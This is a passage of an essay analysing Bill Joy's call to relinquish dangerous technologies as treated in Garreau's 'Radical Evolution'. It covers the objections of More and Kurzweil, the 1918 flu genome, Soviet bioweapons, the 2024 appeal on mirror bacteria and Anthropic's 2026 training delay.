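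In the novel, the remedy backfires, and the creature takes revenge by killing Victor's closest friend and his bride. Readers have long disagreed about whether Victor's main fault was making the creature or deserting it. Joy's essay fits the first reading. Under the second, inventors have a duty to look after what they make, which is much less demanding than giving up the work.

### Whether the fears belong together

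The chapter describes three kinds of fear: Joy and Rees fear extinction or mass death, Fukuyama fears political breakdown, and Kass and McKibben fear a loss of dignity or meaning. Bostrom's complaint that Garreau should have kept such worries apart is most convincing where a remedy for one makes another worse. A safe, cheap genetic enhancement given to every child would do nothing about plagues. It would remove much of the inequality that troubles Fukuyama, but McKibben would like it even less than an expensive version, because no child would escape it. A government that prevented plagues by watching every biologist and reading their mail would ease Rees's fear of terrorists but give Fukuyama more reason to fear for liberal democracy.

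The remedies also differ in how completely they have to work. To prevent plagues, Rees and Pinker recommend tighter security and independent monitoring at laboratories that handle lethal pathogens. A single release might cause a disaster, yet they doubt that anyone can enforce such rules worldwide, any more than drug or tax laws. Fukuyama wants regulators to decide which uses of biotechnology to allow, and a democracy could probably survive a few clinics that broke the rules. A regulator who checks only for safety would not help Kass or McKibben, because the procedures they object to might be safe. They would need laws against particular practices, or parents and doctors who refuse to take part.

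There is still a good case for putting the fears in one chapter, since Joy himself had more than one of them. CreativePro's *Notes from the Epicenter* quotes his warning that people who re-engineered themselves into "several separate and unequal species" would threaten the equality on which democracy rests. Bradley notes that Joy and Fukuyama both want to restrict the technologies. One fear could also lead to another. Rubin argues that a rule against harming others assumes an equality and solidarity that might not survive enhancement, so a political breakdown could end in killing. McKibben later combined the fears in *Falter*, which, according to REDEF's *No Happy Ending*, treats genetic engineering and artificial intelligence as threats to both human existence and identity.

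These are good reasons to interview the critics together, but they don't mean that the critics foresee the same catastrophe or the same date for it. The grouping also seems to have hidden some of their warnings. Fukuyama, Kass and McKibben were all in the chapter to warn about technologies that succeed, but Rubin, who shares many of Kass's concerns, barely noticed. He thought that Garreau's Hell results from technologies that fail or get out of control, and that Garreau gives "scant attention" to the possibility that success could be hellish. Rubin also overlooks Joy's malicious biologist, whose plague would work exactly as planned.

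## Joy's call for relinquishment and how Garreau judges it

Joy proposes his remedy, relinquishment, late in his essay and gives it much less space than the dangers. He defines it as limiting "development of the technologies that are too dangerous" by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge, but he doesn't say which kinds. He writes that if people could agree on what they wanted and where they were headed, they might then understand what to give up. He didn't want to end genetic engineering altogether, since he thought rice with built-in vitamin A was probably a good thing if its makers took proper care. Dixon (2000), in *Manifest Technology*, found little practical advice in the essay beyond relinquishment.

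According to Thompson, the Hell chapter repeats Joy's definition and also recommends the precautionary principle, under which people should not create something new unless they are reasonably certain that nothing awful will result. This goes further than relinquishment because it covers everything new and requires inventors to show that their work is safe, whereas Joy would restrict only the lines of research he thinks are dangerous. The principle's effect depends largely on what counts as "reasonably certain", and Joy and Kurzweil would be unlikely to agree on that.

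### Why Joy chose relinquishment

Joy arrived at relinquishment by ruling out the alternatives. Some people proposed leaving Earth and settling the galaxy with probes that copy themselves as they travel. Most of humanity would be left behind, and Joy asked who would take responsibility for them. He also asked whether the settlers would take their problems with them. He could also have objected that self-replicating probes are the kind of technology he feared.

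He also rejected defensive shields. Drexler had proposed a kind of immune system for the biosphere, made of nanomachines that would hunt down dangerous replicators. Joy replied that it might attack the biosphere itself, as in an autoimmune disease. He thought that shields against genetics and robotics would have similar faults, and that developing them would be at least as dangerous as the technologies themselves. This worry is reasonable for nanomachines but doesn't fit medicine very well, because a vaccine is much less dangerous than the disease it prevents.

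Joy thought it would be harder to verify relinquishment of these technologies than it had been to verify limits on nuclear weapons, because radioactivity reveals a nuclear test and civil and military nuclear work were fairly separate. A laboratory studying a virus might be making a vaccine or a weapon. Inspectors would therefore need access to companies' buildings and computer networks on a scale nobody had tried. Joy expected strong resistance to the loss of privacy, and he suggested new protections for intellectual property so that companies could admit inspectors without losing their secrets. He also wanted scientists and engineers to adopt a code of conduct resembling the Hippocratic oath, and to report violations even at high personal cost.

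### The objections of More and Kurzweil

The philosopher Max More answered Joy in May 2000 in the Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*. More had co-founded the institute, which promoted the use of technology to overcome human limits. He argued that relinquishment could not work because six billion people would never agree to give up technologies that offered them cures, wealth and weapons. Governments had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, even though these are terrifying and fairly easy to detect. If only the responsible countries stopped, the irresponsible ones would get ahead, so More wanted open societies to develop the technologies faster and work on defences.

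Max More compared Joy's reasoning to Pascal's Wager, which holds that believing in God is the best bet because belief requires little sacrifice and unbelief risks eternal damnation. Relinquishment would be a similarly easy bet if it required little sacrifice and greatly reduced the risk of extinction. More rejected both premises, arguing that relinquishment had practically no chance of succeeding globally and that people would die of diseases that the forbidden technologies might have cured.

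This disagreement depends on how partial compliance would affect the risk of extinction. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that full compliance would cut that risk by ten percentage points but has only a one in 100 chance of happening. The expected benefit is then a tenth of a point. If partial compliance raised the risk by even two tenths of a point, trying would do more harm than good. If it lowered the risk slightly, trying would help, though perhaps not enough to justify the sacrifice. More therefore has to show both that some people won't stop and that the others make things worse by stopping.

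Joy answered some of this that year in *An Interview with Bill Joy*. He told Casey Walker that attackers have an advantage because defence has to be perfect, and that no one can prepare for every virus, known and unknown. He admitted that society lacked the institutions to make such choices and would have to create them. He also suggested, more mildly than in his essay, that people might avoid much of the danger if they agreed that they didn't need to rush.

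Joy overstates the need for a perfect defence, since one that stops most outbreaks would still save many lives. His milder proposal is a better reply to More's point about the sick, because it would delay cures rather than forbid them, but some people would still die waiting. More's moral argument is weakest where he says that survival alone isn't enough, so relinquishment might be wrong even if it improved humanity's odds of surviving. People may take that risk with their own lives, but More would be taking it for everyone else as well. He also dismissed genetic engineering as an insignificant danger compared with nanotechnology and runaway artificial intelligence, although it faced the fewest technical obstacles of the technologies Joy warned about.

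Kurzweil's main objection was that a broad ban would drive research underground, where less scrupulous people would continue it without oversight. But he accepted what he called fine-grained relinquishment, meaning narrow bans on especially dangerous technologies, such as machines that can copy themselves in the natural environment. Max More accepted this too, provided it was voluntary and safer methods were available. Kurzweil's objection applies better to terrorists than to companies, which need investors and customers. Joy told Walker that he worried less about a James Bond villain than about a normal business venture with a disastrous result nobody had foreseen. A ban might stop such a venture even if it couldn't stop a villain.

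### The 1918 influenza genome

In 2005 Joy and Kurzweil jointly protested in The New York Times after the US government published the full genome of the 1918 influenza virus in GenBank, a public database. Scientists had reconstructed the virus, which killed about 50 million people in 1918. Joy and Kurzweil called publication "extremely foolish" in a passage that Boing Boing (2005) reproduced the same day.

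In *A recipe for destruction* (2005), Kurzweil and Joy compared the genome to the design of an atomic bomb, except that, as in Joy's essay, nobody would need rare materials to use it. Someone could try to build the virus or, more easily, add its genes to an ordinary flu virus. They thought a bomb in a city might kill a million people and the virus tens of millions. They proposed publishing specific findings, such as a mutation that might help explain why the virus was so deadly, but giving the complete sequence only to scientists who offered suitable security assurances.

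This request was much smaller than the one Joy made in 2000. It sought to restrict one precisely identified piece of information, the genome, and not the research itself. Kurzweil and Joy also called for a new Manhattan Project to develop defences against viruses, although Joy had earlier dismissed that kind of protection as too dangerous or too late. They admitted it was too late to recall the genome, since anyone could already have copied it. A narrow restriction has to come before publication, when the scientists involved may be the only people who know there is anything to restrict.

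### Garreau's verdict

Garreau does not directly judge relinquishment in *Prevail*. Readers must infer his view from what he writes about Lanier and from the lists at the end of the chapter.

In Garreau's paraphrase, Lanier agrees with Joy that The Curve could lead to mortal danger, but with Kurzweil that people probably can't stop radical evolution "by willing it gone". He wouldn't give up transcendence even if he could. By transcendence he means going beyond human nature as people now understand it, mainly through new ways of connecting with one another. He thinks it is reasonable to ask why people can't be satisfied with what they have, but he expects trouble from "a clever species sitting around on the planet with nothing to do".

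Lanier also doubts that the machines would work well enough to destroy anyone. Software gets buggier as it grows, so he expects that nanobots would crash before they could eat humanity. Joy had also spent much of his career struggling with unreliable software, but he concluded that people overestimate their ability to design things and should be careful. Joy's conclusion is safer, because a bug might disable either a weapon or whatever was keeping it under control, and an engineered virus doesn't need software to spread.

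Garreau states the premises of any Prevail Scenario in his own voice. He says that people have "an uncanny history of muddling through", and that ordinary people facing overwhelming odds can rise to the occasion, as the British did against Nazi Germany. Lanier, who denies that technology determines history, says that success means stronger links between humans rather than between transistors.

These premises don't fit well with Joy's hope that humanity might agree on a destination and give up whatever leads elsewhere. A broad ban on knowledge assumes that reason can project human destiny, because somebody has to say in advance where the research will lead. Garreau finds this same assumption in both the Heaven and Hell scenarios. But he leaves plenty of room for refusing particular changes. In the Prevail scenario, he writes, people succeed "in practical ways" at slowing changes they regard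 as harmful. He doesn't count rhetoric, or protests that merely move the work from North America to Asia.

Garreau's early warning signs of the Prevail scenario include researchers who voluntarily stop working on topics they consider too dangerous, and researchers who turn down money for such work and lose promotion and tenure as a result. Another is worldwide agreement that certain technologies are worth slowing or stopping. These signs, along with his warning against ignoring Joy, suggest that Garreau doubted wholesale relinquishment but would have welcomed selective restraint, as long as it worked.

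That view is sensible, but it offers little guidance on how to make restraint work. Garreau concedes that an unkind reader might say Prevail "expects a very large miracle". Some of his signs don't require anyone to choose restraint. For example, progress might slow because computer chips reached a physical limit. His example of success, nuclear weapons, is also narrower than relinquishment, because countries avoided using them in war during the second half of the 20th century but still built tens of thousands.

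Thompson thinks Garreau expects too much of people. He would have balanced the "Prevail" chapter, and the "Transcend" chapter that follows it, with chapters called "Flounder" and "Limit". Thompson, a professor of religion, writes about human sinfulness, but his point that people tend to make self-centred decisions doesn't depend on theology. He cites the book's many DARPA examples. Countries that build technology to defend themselves against rivals will find it hard to trust those rivals to stop building it.

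### Biological weapons

The Soviet Union's conduct gave some support to Thompson's objection, in the case that Joy called "a shining example of relinquishment". In November 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons without waiting for other countries to do the same. The United States destroyed its stockpile and kept only defensive research. Joy explains that these weapons took enormous effort to create but would then be easy to copy, so developing them would create new threats to the United States. The Biological Weapons Convention, which banned the weapons internationally, opened for signature in 1972.

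The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its own programme. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise and employed tens of thousands of people. Ken Alibek, its former deputy head, later recalled that he and his colleagues hadn't believed Nixon and had assumed the Americans were hiding a programme too. The United States had stopped, but it could not prove this to people who expected it to cheat.

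It was just as hard to prove that the Soviet Union hadn't stopped. In 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had urged Nixon's government to give up the weapons, at first found this plausible. He led a team to the city in 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, and showed that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of a military laboratory. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, acknowledged the weapons programme the same year.

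Joy cites Meselson in a footnote, but his argument leaves out the Soviet programme. He also proposes a verification system like the one for biological weapons, only much larger. But in 2000 the Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors. Diplomats were still negotiating an inspection agreement, and the talks collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft.

Still, it is hard to show that American restraint made the world more dangerous, though More's argument predicts that it would. Nixon's decision made sense even if the Soviet Union cheated, because the United States had nuclear weapons to deter an attack and stopped producing knowledge that others might steal. Restraint is much harder for a country or company that would fall behind by stopping, and Joy thought that commercial competition would put nearly everyone in that position.

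### Mirror bacteria

In December 2024, 38 scientists asked their colleagues not to create mirror bacteria, which do not yet exist. Many of the molecules in living things have a handedness. Natural proteins use left-handed amino acids, and natural DNA uses right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would be made of molecules with the opposite handedness. In *Confronting Risks of Mirror Life*, published in *Science*, the scientists warned that such a cell might evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants, and might also resist the viruses and other predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check. If it escaped, it could copy itself and spread.

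They recommended that nobody make mirror organisms unless compelling evidence emerged that these would not be extraordinarily dangerous, and they asked funders not to support the work. The recommendation is close to the precautionary principle, though it applies to only one kind of organism. One of the scientists, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, had been trying to build a mirror cell and gave it up. This restraint is almost exactly what Garreau listed as a sign of Prevail, and it happened without a law or a disaster.

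It also required relatively little sacrifice. The scientists thought a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away, so no company had to withdraw a product and no army had to destroy a weapon. They left researchers free to make individual mirror molecules, which could be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. No rival had built a mirror bacterium, so there is little evidence yet about whether rivals would stop.

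The appeal did not create any inspectors either. For now, the work is difficult and expensive, so outsiders can learn something about it from grants, publications and orders for the unusual chemicals involved. These sources will become less reliable if the chemistry gets cheaper. A mirror ribosome, a mirror-image version of the cell's protein-making machine, may be the hardest thing to classify, because it would help chemists produce mirror drugs but would also be a big step towards a mirror cell.

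### Anthropic's training delay

Artificial intelligence is a harder test, because the companies are already racing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, called for slower progress so that work on preventing risks could keep up. On November 30 he announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the main stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. According to Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026), he said no security incident had prompted the decision and Anthropic would wait longer if necessary. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what people intend, and to protect its weights, the files a thief could copy and run.

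Anthropic's rivals did not pause when it did. OpenAI disclosed the same day that it had paused training and evaluation of its strongest models in September for safety work, according to Yicai's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026). OpenAI said the pause had hurt it competitively. The two companies paused separately, two months apart, so neither pause held back the whole industry.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that Anthropic's delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, about a twentieth of the six weeks, because Anthropic's other research continued. Lifland's *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) gives this estimate, though Lifland thinks it is slightly too low. Anthropic also planned to wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it in research to improve later ones. If the company kept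 this up throughout the period of rapid progress, the group's model predicts that AI would become able to fully automate AI research about two weeks later than it otherwise would, and to do nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later.

A few days would barely meet Garreau's requirement that resistance have an actual effect. But the delay was also meant to give Anthropic time for repairs, which the forecast doesn't measure. Yicai reports that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety-related projects and had found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. If that work prevents a theft, the delay could be worth much more than two or three days.

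Outsiders know about the delay mainly because Amodei told them. Large data centres are difficult to hide, but an observer can't tell whether one is training a new model or running an old one. Amodei said that Anthropic had embedded evaluators with access similar to an employee's, and Lotz reports that Amodei wants legislation to include such evaluators. They could check a claim like this from the inside, roughly as Joy wanted inspectors to do, but a company that invites them can also ask them to leave.

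Garreau's condition about moving the work to another continent matters most for China. In a passage reproduced in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Amodei says American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. He rejects a general pause as "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far more than the American lead allows. He would pause as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing the race.

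More warned in 2000 that partial relinquishment meant unilateral disarmament. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,386 employees of AI companies, made a similar argument, saying that competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone. It said the world did not yet have the technical and governance tools for slowing everyone together, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them.
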